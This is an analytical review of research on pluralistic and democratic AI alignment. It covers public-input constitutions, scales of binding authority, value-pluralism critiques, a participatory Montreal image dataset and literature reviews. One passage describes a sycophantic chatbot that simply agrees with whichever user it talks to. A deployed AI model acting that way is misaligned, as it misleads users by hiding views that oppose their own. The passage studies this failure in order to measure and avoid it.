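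The formula for the margin of error does not include population size, so a random sample of a thousand can serve a large country about as well as a small one. The number of participants alone is therefore a weak objection to Collective Constitutional AI. Two other problems are more serious. The formula assumes random sampling, so it does not account for people whom the recruiters could not reach or screened out. The votes were also spread thinly across 275 statements. An even split would have given each statement about 139 votes, only about 49 of them from the smaller group. At 85% agreement, that group's margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, which is a lot for a group with a veto.

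Qiu also extended Arrow's result to samples. When each issue has three or more outcomes and there is no restriction on how they combine, no method can reliably meet all three requirements of respecting unanimity, comparing two outcomes only by people's preferences between them, and reaching a settled answer whenever the population is not evenly split. For example, if a city is divided into equal thirds with the same preferences as the three residents, a clear majority prefers one option in each pair, but following all three majorities ranks the options in a circle, however many people are asked.

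Other members of these groups also had work in Vancouver. NeurIPS lists one entry by Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, with Parand Alamdari and Soroush Ebadian. Procaccia had already worked with David Parkes on how groups make choices when their members' preferences change, and co-wrote a 2023 paper on generative social choice, which deals with open-ended outcomes instead of a fixed list of candidates. Another entry is by eight of the people who wrote *Democratic AI is Possible*, so it was probably an earlier version of that argument. A third has the same seven authors as Konya's paper on collective dialogues.

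### Asking the public for goals and experts for rules

In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) question whether the public should judge a chatbot's answers at all. Someone rating advice for a person in a health crisis wants that person to survive, but may be wrong about which advice would help. Two raters with the same aim can therefore disagree, and their disagreement looks like a conflict of values. For this reason, Konya and colleagues asked the public what a chatbot should achieve and experts how to achieve it.

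They tested this on questions about mental health, from general information to high-risk situations. About 300 Americans discussed the goals on Remesh. GPT-4 drafted objectives from the statements with the broadest support, and seven mental-health experts revised them in a two-hour session. Another group of about 300 then voted. They kept an objective if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment of the population, as defined by age, religion, party and other traits.

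The final sets of objectives had 96% to 98% support, and at least 92% in every segment. An earlier process, which asked the public about a policy instead of its goals, had reached 76%. The experts went on to write between 9 and 27 rules for each type of question. They scored how well a rule r served an objective j as

φ(r, j) = share of experts who expect r to help − share who expect it to hurt

A language model graded chatbot answers against each rule, and the team averaged the grades, giving more weight to rules with higher scores. On 65 test answers, this average correlated closely (0.84) with the experts' judgment of whether the answers served the public's objectives.

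The process is weakest at the step from goals to rules. The rules scored only 0.35 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, so on a typical rule many experts expected no effect or disagreed with their colleagues. The goals had near-unanimous support, but the rules that determine an answer came from seven people chosen by the organisers.

Some value conflicts also appear only when someone writes a rule. Nearly everybody wants a chatbot to protect a suicidal user's life and privacy, but people disagree about whether it should alert the user's family. Medical expertise can't settle that disagreement. Konya and colleagues looked for objectives that people share and left the conflicting parts of public will to future work.

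### From advice to binding decisions

None of these processes obliged a company to do anything. Ovadya and colleagues take that objection more seriously than most critics do, and devised a scale for measuring how much power an organisation has handed over.

| Level | Role of the public process |
|---|---|
| L0 | None: the organisation decides alone |
| L1 | Advises the organisation, when asked |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
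| L3 | Makes a binding decision |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under agreed conditions |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes are used |

They place Collective Constitutional AI between L0 and L1. Anthropic chose the task, interpreted the results and used them to train a research model. They report that Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model it released. To reach L2, Anthropic would have had to say beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept or reject the public's principles.

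A process can be binding without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on individual posts, which puts it at L4 for those cases, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. The company's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only advise. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the highest level for every decision, because a company that binds itself to a badly run process is also bound by that process's mistakes. They want organisations to check first whether participants are informed, whether anyone can manipulate the process, and whether the public knows it exists.

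Ovadya and colleagues argue that regulation is necessary but that companies should also run such processes, because regulation is slow, many governments are themselves undemocratic, and AI crosses borders. They add that public processes would harm companies less than forced reorganisation or a loss of trust. These are reasons for a company to consult people, but much weaker reasons for it to give up its veto. At L1, a company can gain much of the goodwill and keep all of the control, though the scale makes it harder to present advice as democracy.

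### From writing principles to testing models, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) put much of its effort into finding out what people want from AI and testing whether existing models provide it. Every two months, its Global Dialogues survey people around the world about AI, through an interface that also collects their reasons. *Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of its work in 2025, counts six dialogues with over 10,000 participants, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds with more than 6,000. The figures may cover different things, but CIP offers its data as a public mandate, so it needs to be clearer about whom it heard.

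The wording of the questions matters just as much. The review reports that 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. The index reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. If both figures come from the same question, one of the summaries changes its meaning, since a person can expect good decisions from a system they do not trust with power.

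CIP uses a platform called Weval to turn public priorities into tests. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped define political bias in AI, producing 400 test prompts and 107 criteria. CIP reports over 70% consensus across the political groups. In another, it worked with Sri Lankan organisations before local elections and found that most models gave generic answers to practical civic questions, often even when the prompt supplied local context. CIP also built Samiksha, a set of more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages with over 100,000 manual evaluations. It did so with Microsoft Research and Karya, which pays workers across India for such tasks.

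These projects answer some of the complaints about the 2023 experiment, because they reach far beyond the United States and local people help write the questions. The tests can also be run on a model without its developer's agreement, though the developer is free to ignore a bad result. CIP says its evaluations influenced model tuning and release planning in 2025, but doesn't name a model that changed. It hopes that by 2027 several governments and companies will use its dialogues and tests when they decide whether to release or buy a model. If a government based its purchases on the results, developers would have some reason to meet the public's criteria, even if they hadn't promised to.

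The theorists continued their own SC4AI series, and Holliday and his co-organisers scheduled its Paris edition in February 2026. None of the theorists was announced as a speaker or panellist for the Seoul edition of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, nor was anyone from CIP, Remesh or the AI & Democracy Foundation. However, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Amy Zhang, who both co-wrote *Democratic AI is Possible*, took part as a keynote speaker and an organiser respectively.

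## Researchers who say the community lacks theory, participation or attention to power

Kasirzadeh argued that many of the community's projects had adopted pluralism without the theory behind it, and the organisers later invited her to speak in Seoul. Some HCI researchers complained that alignment workshops had left their discipline out. A team in Montreal spent two years building a dataset with community organisations. The team's lead author later argued that projects like his can consult people without giving them power over the categories.

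### Pluralism without a theory

In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a short talk recorded by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Kasirzadeh (2024) described her review of projects on collective, democratic and pluralistic alignment. She found many "not at all rooted in any theoretical understanding of value pluralism", although psychologists, economists and anthropologists have studied it at length. She argued that without a theory, nobody can show that one approach is better than another. Developers can also add a few general perspectives to a model and call it pluralistic, which she compared to a kind of "washing".

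The dispute over what alignment training does to a model illustrates the first problem. If training makes a model worse at matching a population's opinions and better at presenting both sides, a benchmark can measure both changes but not whether the model is better overall, because that depends on why someone wanted pluralism.

Kasirzadeh separated two levels of decision. First-order choices cover what counts as a value, which people to ask, how to measure their answers, and how to combine answers that conflict. Second-order choices concern legitimacy, meaning who has the authority to make the first-order choices and through what process. She saw "a little bit of randomness" in how projects made first-order choices, and little justification for those choices. She argued that developers still rely on some idea of legitimacy but leave it implicit.

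Even the choice of measurement can favour one culture over another. In an interview for *Community Perspective*, published by AI2050, the fellowship programme that supports her work, Kasirzadeh gives the example of "manner", one of Paul Grice's principles of good communication. A developer might score a chatbot's manner by how clear and direct it is. In some cultures, people speak indirectly to express more complex relationships, and nobody considers it rude. Even if many raters from those cultures took part, they might still have to use a scale that gives their way of speaking a lower score.

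*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* sets out a closely related scheme under five headings: criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy (COMAL). Its abstract calls existing pluralistic efforts "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect". In her Vancouver workshop paper, Kasirzadeh proposed "value cards", based on the parts of her framework, to keep track of how a system handles pluralism. A card for Collective Constitutional AI, the experiment in which Americans wrote principles for a Claude model, might look like this:

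| Question | Answer for Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|
| What counts as a value? | A short, general statement about how an AI should behave |
| Whose values? | 1,002 American adults who had read or talked about generative AI |
| How did the team measure them? | Votes to agree, disagree or pass |
| How did it handle conflict? | It kept statements with high support in both opinion groups |
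| Who made these choices? | The organisers, without a vote by participants |

The last row would make "value-washing" easier to spot. For example, a company might ask people in fifty countries how friendly its chatbot should sound, make every other decision itself, and advertise the result as pluralistic. The second row of its card would look impressive, but the first would show how little it had asked about, and the last would show that the company had kept control.

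A later review supports Kasirzadeh's complaint, though most of the work it covers is not the work Kasirzadeh criticized. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define a value. The reviewers had expected the papers to discuss human values, but had to add a question about whether each one did. Most relied on preferences instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) had already described this preference-based approach as dominant in the theory and practice of alignment.

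Smart and colleagues reviewed the most cited papers among those that cite four influential works on human feedback and AI assistants. They describe pluralistic research as a recent turn away from that tradition. Their review is therefore good evidence about the work the community was reacting against, but weaker evidence about the community itself, especially since the sample ends in 2024.

Several of the community's best-known papers start from a theory. *Value Kaleidoscope* begins with value pluralism, and a philosopher worked on it. Conitzer and colleagues use social choice theory, and *Democratic AI is Possible*, which Kasirzadeh co-wrote, draws on democratic theory. Her criticism is fair if it applies to many projects, as she said, but not if it applies to the whole community.

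It is also unclear how much additional theory would settle. Kasirzadeh suggests borrowing from psychology, for example moral foundations theory or Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Both describe what people care about, but they do not determine whose concerns should prevail when those concerns conflict, and choosing between the two theories is itself a first-order choice. Kasirzadeh accepts in her workshop paper that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism. A theory can still help developers explain their choices and help critics see when a method does not fit the explanation.

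*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a harder objection, based on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that some values conflict and have no common scale to weigh them on. The paper applies this to systems that pursue several goals at once, which must still settle on one option when they act. Such a system can use hidden weights, which assumes the common scale that Berlin denied, break the tie arbitrarily, which abandons the claim to follow human values, or ask a person every time, which is impractical on a large scale. The paper says alignment researchers "have not reckoned with" this problem.

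That is a little unfair to Sorensen and colleagues, who acknowledged the problem in the roadmap but did not solve it. The objection is also weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions. The chatbot can explain why access for wheelchair users conflicts with cleaner air on the car-free streets and leave the decision to the city, but an AI system that controls the traffic barriers has to open them or keep them shut.

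The Vancouver organisers invited the philosopher Seth Lazar to speak on the foundations of pluralistic alignment. NeurIPS lists a video of the talk but no abstract, and the notice from his research group, MINT Lab, gives only the title and date, so neither record shows what he argued. According to the lab, in other work he has developed the idea of an "Algorithmic City" to examine the power of intermediaries when algorithms mediate relations between people. The roadmap's three forms of pluralism describe a model's answers and include no term for that kind of power.

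### Was human-computer interaction absent?

Shen and colleagues, who organised the bidirectional alignment workshops, made a different criticism of the community in their proposal for the 2026 CHI workshop, released in December 2025. They named three alignment workshops at machine-learning conferences, including the one in Vancouver, and wrote that the voice of the HCI community had been "notably absent".

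This is wrong about the Vancouver workshop if taken literally. At least two of the organisers, including Mitchell Gordon, work on HCI, as does the keynote speaker Michael Bernstein. NeurIPS also lists as authors Jessica Hullman, Eric Gilbert and Max Van Kleek, who all study how people use computing systems.

The two groups also knew each other. Hua Shen, the proposal's first author, initiated a tutorial on human-AI alignment at NeurIPS in December 2025, and Gordon taught one part of it, *Pluralistic and Collective Alignment* (2025). The proposal appeared about three weeks later. Claiming a gap in existing workshops helped Shen and colleagues argue for a new one.

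It would be fairer to say that HCI researchers took part, but that the community rarely studied how people interact with AI systems. Most of its measurements compare a model's answer with a list of views, a survey result or a person's past choices. HCI researchers might instead follow people as they use a system to see whether they notice what it leaves out, whether they can correct it, and whether using it changes their minds.

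*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that pluralism depends on how a model interacts with users, not only on the spread of its answers. When a user makes a claim about contested values, the model should not hide the disagreement by agreeing with them. If its view differs from the user's, it should be able to maintain that view under pressure. If it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it did so for a reason or only to please them.

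A model could fail all three conditions and still match the population perfectly. Suppose residents tell a chatbot what they think of the car-free streets before asking for its opinion, and it agrees with everyone. It will back the plan in 80% of conversations with people in the centre, 20% of those with people in the suburbs, and half of all conversations. Distributional pluralism requires these proportions, yet the chatbot has not shown any resident an opposing view. The usual survey tests would probably miss this behaviour because they do not first tell the model the user's opinion.

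Researchers could catch this failure without a long study by adding a stated opinion to each test question and checking whether the answer still covers the other reasonable views. This would test Overton pluralism under harder conditions. Automatic tests like this are easy enough to repeat for every new model, whereas a developer may replace a model before a year-long user study is finished. But only research with users can show whether people read the second half of a balanced answer, or whether they come to depend on the system for their opinions.

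### LIVS

*LIVS*, the Montreal dataset from Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025), shows how much participation a pluralistic project can include. The researchers wanted an image generator to produce pictures of public spaces that local people would find inclusive. They presented an earlier version, *MID-Space*, in Vancouver as a way to share power over urban design. They argued that the few people who can draw a convincing picture of a future square have unusual influence over what gets built.

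The team contacted 100 organisations in Montreal and worked with 30 of them, including disability, migrant and LGBTQ+ groups. After two introductory workshops, the main stages were:

| Stage | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ideas | 28 people in six workshops | 634 concepts |
| Choosing criteria | 18 people in a workshop, plus 34 interviews | Six criteria |
| Describing scenes | 24 people in a workshop | 440 prompts for the image generator |
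| Comparing images | 18 people in five two-week batches | 35,510 usable comparisons |

The six criteria were accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. GPT-4o wrote about 2,910 further prompts, so participants wrote only about one in eight of the prompts. Each comparison showed two images and three of the six criteria, because people had found all six at once too difficult. For each criterion, the annotator moved a slider toward the better image or left it in the middle.

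Mushkani and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse examples. DPO needs one winner per pair, so the team took a majority vote across the criteria. If an annotator preferred the left image for comfort and invitingness but the right one for accessibility, the training data recorded only that the left image was better. The team also left out neutral ratings.

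In 2,200 new comparisons, annotators preferred the trained model about 700 times and the original about 300 times. They were neutral around 1,100 times, or in about half the comparisons (the published figures are rounded and do not sum exactly to the total). When they had a preference, they chose the trained model about 70% of the time. The trained model drew clearer paths and more seating, but did not consistently include the ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs that some residents would need most.

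The neutral ratings are hard to interpret. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that some annotators saw good and bad in both images, while others saw no relevant difference. Neutral answers were more common for inclusivity and diversity, which are harder to see in a picture than physical features such as benches are. They were also more common for images from GPT-4o's prompts than for those from participants' prompts, possibly because GPT-4o's prompts had less local detail.

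The dataset contains many comparisons, but its eighteen annotators cannot represent a city of about two million. The team acknowledges that its results may not apply to other places. Two annotators who joined late and missed the earlier workshops showed no clear preference for the trained model, whereas most of the others preferred it at least slightly. Helping to choose the criteria may have affected how people judged the images, although two people are far too few to show that.

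### Fixed categories

A year later, the lead author used LIVS to illustrate a wider problem. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argued that AI systems impose an "ontology", by which he means a working set of assumptions about what exists, what a system can measure and what counts as evidence. One person may see a street as a route to work, another as a place where police stop them, and another as the place where a friend died. Before anyone rates a picture, the people building a system to score streets for safety have chosen which of these meanings it will record.

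Mushkani calls the resulting loss "ontological flattening" and sets four conditions for it: the original idea is contested or depends on context; the system fixes it as a category, score or rule; the system erases the disagreement or treats it as noise; and the people affected have no real way to challenge the result. Every AI system has to simplify, and he accepts this if the developers document it, keep a record of dissent, limit how the system is used, and let people seek changes.

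He also separates outcome pluralism, which concerns the variety of a system's answers, from procedural pluralism, which concerns power over the system's categories, evidence and revisions. The roadmap's three forms are all types of outcome pluralism. A chatbot could describe a planning dispute from five perspectives and assume in each that a photograph shows whether a street is accessible. A wheelchair user who knows that the station lift is usually broken could not challenge that assumption by asking for a sixth perspective.

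LIVS only partly fits this argument. Participants supplied the original concepts and helped reduce them to six criteria, so they had more influence over the categories than people in most alignment projects. The clearest loss came later, when the team combined several judgments into one winner and discarded the neutral ones. Mushkani acknowledges the community's role in defining the criteria and describes the remaining problem as a risk from compression. He suggests predicting preferences separately for each criterion and reporting how many people were neutral. Machine-learning researchers could do both without changing who controls the project.

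Another of his cases supports the argument better. For a benchmark on urban scenes, 12 people labelled 100 images along 30 dimensions that the researchers had fixed before testing seven models. On some dimensions, the participants disagreed more than they would have by chance. An accuracy score on those dimensions is misleading because it compares a model's answers with a consensus that did not exist.

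Mushkani proposes an audit called Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance. For each project, an auditor would ask whether people can contest the categories, whether different kinds of knowledge count as evidence, whether participants have decision rights, whether evaluations preserve disagreement, and who remains responsible after release. The auditor would mark each item as documented, partly documented, absent or unknown. Minutes from a workshop would be evidence that people spoke, but not that anyone had to act on what they said. Ovadya and colleagues make the same distinction with their scale, which runs from advice to binding decisions.

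He acknowledges how little he has tested. All three cases come from his own research on urban spaces, and he did not reanalyse the data from those earlier projects. He chose the cases partly because they suited the theme, which he admits risks confirming what he already believed. He interviewed 11 experts, but used the interviews to refine his concepts and reports no individual answers. Nobody has shown that two auditors would reach the same result, or that an audit would improve a system.

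The strongest objection to these new powers is that, if the 30 organisations could veto a model used across Montreal, they would be deciding for many residents who had never chosen them. People with time for workshops may also differ from those without it. Mushkani recognises that participation can become a burden, and calls for payment, accessible meetings and limits on what organisers ask of people. These measures would make taking part fairer without making the participants representative. A city could add a random sample of residents or let elected councillors settle appeals, although either would give the organisations less control.

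Companies have little commercial reason to hand over this control. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that developers can in principle preserve disagreement, but that standard products reward consistency, ease of use and scale. Developers therefore tend to smooth out differences unless an institution explicitly commits to keeping them. On this view, better training methods help only if someone with authority over the product wants to use them.

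### Critics on the programme

The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop hosted many of these critics. In Vancouver, it accepted Kasirzadeh's paper, the Montreal team's dataset and *Model Plurality*, in which Christina Lu and Max Van Kleek warned that AI models could homogenise "the very ontologies with which we think". Mushkani criticised fixed categories in a paper for the 2026 Seoul workshop, where Kasirzadeh was due to give a keynote.

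The workshop's reviewers were evidently willing to accept work that criticised the field's main methods. Organisers can easily add one more non-archival poster, but few people get a keynote, so the keynote is stronger evidence of openness. Neither the poster nor the keynote shows how critics fared in general, because the organisers have not published the rejected papers.

Signs that the criticism changed other researchers' work are harder to find. Mushkani built on Kasirzadeh's framework, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) presents COMAL as a test of democratic legitimacy. But most works in Wu and Bodhwani's 2026 review left out information that a value card would require. Some of those works predate Kasirzadeh's proposal, so they could not have followed it.

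The Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's 2026 call did not require authors to say whose values they had measured or who had chosen the method, though the organisers could have asked for this. The workshop also told authors that they did not need to submit a checklist.

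## Did machine-learning researchers narrow the questions?

Computer scientists ran both editions of the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, and they did not require authors to say whose values they had measured. This fits a broader claim that, because machine-learning and language researchers led the community, it preferred questions whose answers they could score on a dataset. If that claim is right, its members compared models' answers with survey responses and did much less work on questions such as who may overrule the company that owns a model.

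The rival explanation is that researchers in any discipline use the data and tools available to them. Pollsters had collected opinions for decades before chatbots existed, and anyone with a modest computer could ask a small language model the same questions. But nobody in 2024 had ten years of records on how chatbots change their users' values, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If so, political scientists with the same data and models would have written much the same papers.

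Both explanations predict many papers that score models against surveys, so those papers do little to distinguish between them. It is more informative to look at which questions researchers neglect. A preference for scores could explain why they neglect questions that need no data, but a shortage of data could not. Of the two, only the shortage could explain why they neglect questions that would be easy to score if someone paid for the data.

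Besides the jury-based benchmark, "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" proposes two other types. A multi-objective benchmark reports scores for several goals separately, and a trade-off steerable benchmark rewards a model for following whatever balance between goals someone requests. These proposals are good evidence that Sorensen and colleagues wanted scores, but not that this preference crowded out other work.

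### Three reviews of the research

Wu and Bodhwani provide the most detailed count. Of the 70 works in their review, 29 qualified for a table that classifies papers by both form of pluralism and human reference. The table has 38 entries because some papers count more than once.

| Form of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
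| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

Eight of the 29 papers appear under both steerable and distributional pluralism, while the four Overton papers appear nowhere else. One likely reason is that a single survey can serve both of the other forms. For distributional pluralism, a researcher compares the model's answers with the survey percentages. For steerable pluralism, the researcher tells the model to answer as a member of some group and checks whether that brings it closer to the group's real answers:

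Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H)

P₀ is the model's distribution of answers without the instruction, P_s is its distribution with the instruction, P_H is the group's distribution in the survey, and D measures the distance between two distributions. Suppose a model's answers favor the car-free streets 50% of the time without the instruction and 5% of the time when it is told to answer as a suburban resident. If 20% of suburban residents in the survey favor them, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15. Δ is positive, even though the model's answers now overstate suburban opposition.

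Overton pluralism needs something most surveys don't provide, a list of the views people hold or consider defensible. Once a researcher has that list, the scoring is simple. Besides coverage, Wu and Bodhwani define

validity = supported views in the answer ÷ all views in the answer

If a chatbot presents all three supported views of the streets plan and adds two that nobody holds, its coverage is 100% but its validity is 60%. Measuring validity would therefore catch the fringe claims that Fu and colleagues' coverage reward doesn't penalize. Overton pluralism can be scored, but scoring it takes more work because someone has to collect the views and then match free text against them. If researchers had simply preferred whatever could be scored, they would have had no reason to avoid it, so the shortage of Overton papers fits the data explanation better.

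The shortage may also be smaller than it appears in the table, which includes only works that stated a pluralistic objective and grounded their human reference in evidence from people. *Modular Pluralism*, the method that combines six small community models, tested all three forms of pluralism, but Wu and Bodhwani list it only under steerable and distributional. They probably left out its Overton test because that test measured coverage of ValuePrism, whose values GPT-4 wrote. The rule is reasonable for judging evidence, but because it excludes work without human data, the table is little help in finding out whether researchers favoured questions for which such data was readily available. Wu and Bodhwani warn that their counts do not measure how common each objective is in the field.

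*Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* (Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, is a review with looser criteria that found a similar imbalance. It sorts methods by the form of pluralism they support. The entries in its chart add up to 9 for Overton pluralism, 32 for steerable, 18 for distributional and 5 for all three. Overton pluralism again has far fewer entries than either of the other two forms, so Wu and Bodhwani's rule is unlikely to have produced the whole gap.

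Even nine is probably too many. One of them, Collective Constitutional AI, kept only the principles that both opinion groups supported, which is nearly the opposite of presenting every reasonable view. Shetty and colleagues also define a reasonable answer as one that the majority of the population would agree with, whereas the roadmap requires agreement from only a significant part. If a city split evenly over car-free streets, neither side would have a majority, so under their definition the model would have no reasonable answer to present.

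They call for more research on Overton pluralism because there is so little and because they want general-purpose models to support it. They say it is awkward to study because the answers are long and what counts as reasonable depends on context. The gaps they identify are mostly technical. They include conversations of several turns, AI agents, changes in values over time and between places, safety risks, and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings). They don't list the question of who should decide what a model does, even though they include a 15-week observational study of policy-writing workshops at a commercial AI laboratory.

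In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) studied a wider field, covering any attempt to make AI behave in socially desirable ways. They started with papers from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research, and narrowed them down in stages.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Abstracts in English | 37,260 |
| At least two keywords, such as "moral" or "feedback" | 1,089 |
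| Without clusters on other topics, such as medicine and code | 790 |
| About alignment, according to three annotators | 497 |
| About social aspects of alignment, and about text | 281 |

The annotators then labelled the behaviour each paper aimed for. They most often chose "underspecified", for abstracts that did not state a target clearly. Safety dominated the rest, with middle-sized groups on culture, demographic factors and bias. Relatively few papers examined whether a model's values or moral judgments suited a population. Dönmez and Falenska also found that authors rarely gave theoretical reasons for their design choices.

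This supports the complaint that language-technology researchers leave the social question vague, but the labels come from titles and abstracts, and an author may explain the target later in the paper. The keywords also make some papers easier to find than others. "Alignment", "preferences", "feedback" and "reinforcement" are all on the list, so a paper on ordinary RLHF could match four times, while a paper on who should regulate chatbots might not match at all.

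The review also offers some support for the rival explanation. The 75 papers that treat alignment as combining and optimising preferences are, in Dönmez and Falenska's words, "shaped by the availability of preference data". Researchers had large collections of people's choices between two answers, so they used those choices as a proxy for values. But every paper in the corpus comes from language technology, so the review cannot show whether another discipline, such as political science or philosophy, would have used the same data differently.

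### Papers accepted in Vancouver

The 2024 Pluralistic Alignment Workshop offers a small test of whether researchers' disciplines are linked to the questions they ask. It accepted at least 44 papers, counting the 42 that NeurIPS lists plus one single-author paper each by Kasirzadeh and Tianyi Qiu. All 42 listed papers have at least two authors, so the list probably omits all single-author papers. That would leave out philosophers in particular, since they often write alone.

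The list gives no titles, but other conference records and the archive ML Anthology supply them for ten of the papers, including the four described here. Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed ways of giving a system a separate reward for each goal instead of one number. Harland and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, proposed switching between behaviours that a system has already learned as its users' preferences shift. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, trained a language model whose balance between goals can change while it is in use, without a separate model for each balance. Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak, in *Plurals*, built software in which several language models discuss a task from different viewpoints and a moderator sums up.

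The table is an original classification, and the fields are approximate.

| Paper | Question | Authors' main fields | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | How can a model learn differing preferences? | Machine learning | Method, with scores on three preference datasets |
| Wang and colleagues | How can a model change its balance between goals? | Machine learning | Method, with scores on two summarisation datasets |
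| *MID-Space* | What do local people want public spaces to look like? | Machine learning and urban design | Dataset |
| Vamplew and colleagues | What can multi-goal training do for pluralism? | Reinforcement learning | Overview |
| Harland and colleagues | How can a system follow changing preferences? | Reinforcement learning | Proposal for a method |
| Klassen and colleagues | Can a system satisfy different people at different times? | AI planning | Position paper |
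| Qiu | When does a sample of votes represent a population? | Theory of AI and voting | Proofs |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | How can models deliberate? | HCI | Software |
| *Model Plurality* | At which levels should AI be more varied? | HCI | Taxonomy |
| Kasirzadeh | Who decides which values count? | Philosophy | Conceptual framework |

Nine of the ten papers have at least one author from computing, but only three centre on a dataset. Many of the computer scientists contributed arguments, overviews and proofs, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the claim, that training in machine learning makes people avoid whatever they can't score.

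Ten papers out of at least 44 are too few to estimate the workshop's make-up, and they are not a random sample. Three more entries probably match known papers, judging by their authors. One Vancouver entry has the same four names that Hugging Face lists for the Janus paper, which presents a method with benchmark scores. The other two, by Ovadya's and Konya's teams, are about public decisions, so adding all three leaves the sample as mixed as before.

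Authors from outside computing contributed to at least six of the 42 listed entries. Sydney Levine, a cognitive scientist, worked on two. The others involved Kasirzadeh, the philosopher David Danks, the economist Glen Weyl, and Lisa Schirch, who studies peacebuilding. Most of them wrote with computer scientists, so it's unclear from the entries who chose the questions.

The reviews may make the field look narrower than the workshop was. Shetty and colleagues' chart covers methods, and Wu and Bodhwani's table requires an empirical reference, so neither has an obvious place for a philosophical framework. The classification covers only Vancouver. The Seoul organisers promised to post their accepted papers, but three weeks before the meeting their site had no list.

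### Safety limits

A chatbot that serves people with conflicting values still has to refuse some requests whatever its users want, and somebody has to decide which. The Seoul organisers named AI safety among the fields they hoped to bring together, according to ICML, but none of the fourteen topics in their call was about such limits. The organisers of PlurVA-LLM, the language-technology workshop on plural values, treated safety as something to move away from, writing in their call that existing studies had mostly dealt with "generic safety" or with a single core value (ACL, 2026).

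The usual multi-objective methods can let a user's preferences override safety. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control* (2026), a position paper at ICML, separates goals that a system may trade off from constraints that should be non-negotiable. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a refusal scores 0.3 and 1.0. A user who gives helpfulness 80% of the weight gets the dangerous answer, by 0.80 to 0.44. If the developer instead requires a safety score of at least 0.9, this rules out the dangerous answer before any weighting. The paper proposes learning both the goals and the safety limits in training, then letting people adjust the goals in use, because retraining a large model for every combination of preferences would be too expensive.

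Even a fixed limit reflects someone's judgment, because people disagree about what is toxic or dangerous. Several teams have measured how they disagree. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, 25 from each person. The participants rated chatbots' answers on five dimensions, including toxicity and emotional awareness, and the team examined how raters' demographics and the design of the training process affected the model. Dönmez and Falenska cite a 2025 study of differing views of safety, by Charvi Rastogi and others, mainly at Google, to support the point that developers cannot treat either the criteria for judging a model or the relevant population as universal.

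These counter-examples show that a team could collect suitable data from about a thousand people and score the results in the ordinary way, so neither a lack of data nor a dislike of unscoreable questions explains why the call omitted the topic. The organisers may have thought of safety limits as another community's job.

### Authority, agents and long-term effects

The data explanation is weakest for binding authority over companies. Researchers can argue about who should make the final decision on a chatbot's rules without a dataset, as Ovadya and colleagues did with their scale from advice to binding decisions. Testing such an arrangement is harder, because a company has to agree to be bound or at least give researchers access. The 15-week study of policy workshops depended on that access.

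*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* attributes the loss of disagreement to current deployment incentives rather than to researchers, and explicitly says it is not dismissing pluralistic alignment research. If that is right, a community full of political theorists would have met the same resistance, though they would have been more likely to write about it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* suggests that such writing was needed, since it calls the conditions in which companies deploy models perhaps the most overlooked influence on whether pluralism survives a conversation.

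An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as searching, writing and running code, or making bookings, instead of only answering. The "agents" in *Plurals*, however, are language models that take part in a simulated discussion, so the software does not deal with conflicts over what a system should do in the world. Those conflicts are hard for all three forms in the roadmap because, for example, a city's traffic barriers must be either open or shut.

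Klassen and colleagues proposed one solution in 2024, temporal pluralism, in which a system reflects different people's values at different times. Suppose a system decides whether to close the streets to cars on each of ten weekends. Residents of the centre are happy only when the streets are closed, and residents of the suburbs only when they are open. A system that always closes the streets pleases the centre's residents ten times and the suburbs' residents never, while one that alternates pleases each group five times. Because the groups are equally large and one of them is happy each weekend, a test that averages satisfaction decision by decision gives both systems the same score. A researcher has to track each group's satisfaction over time to see the difference.

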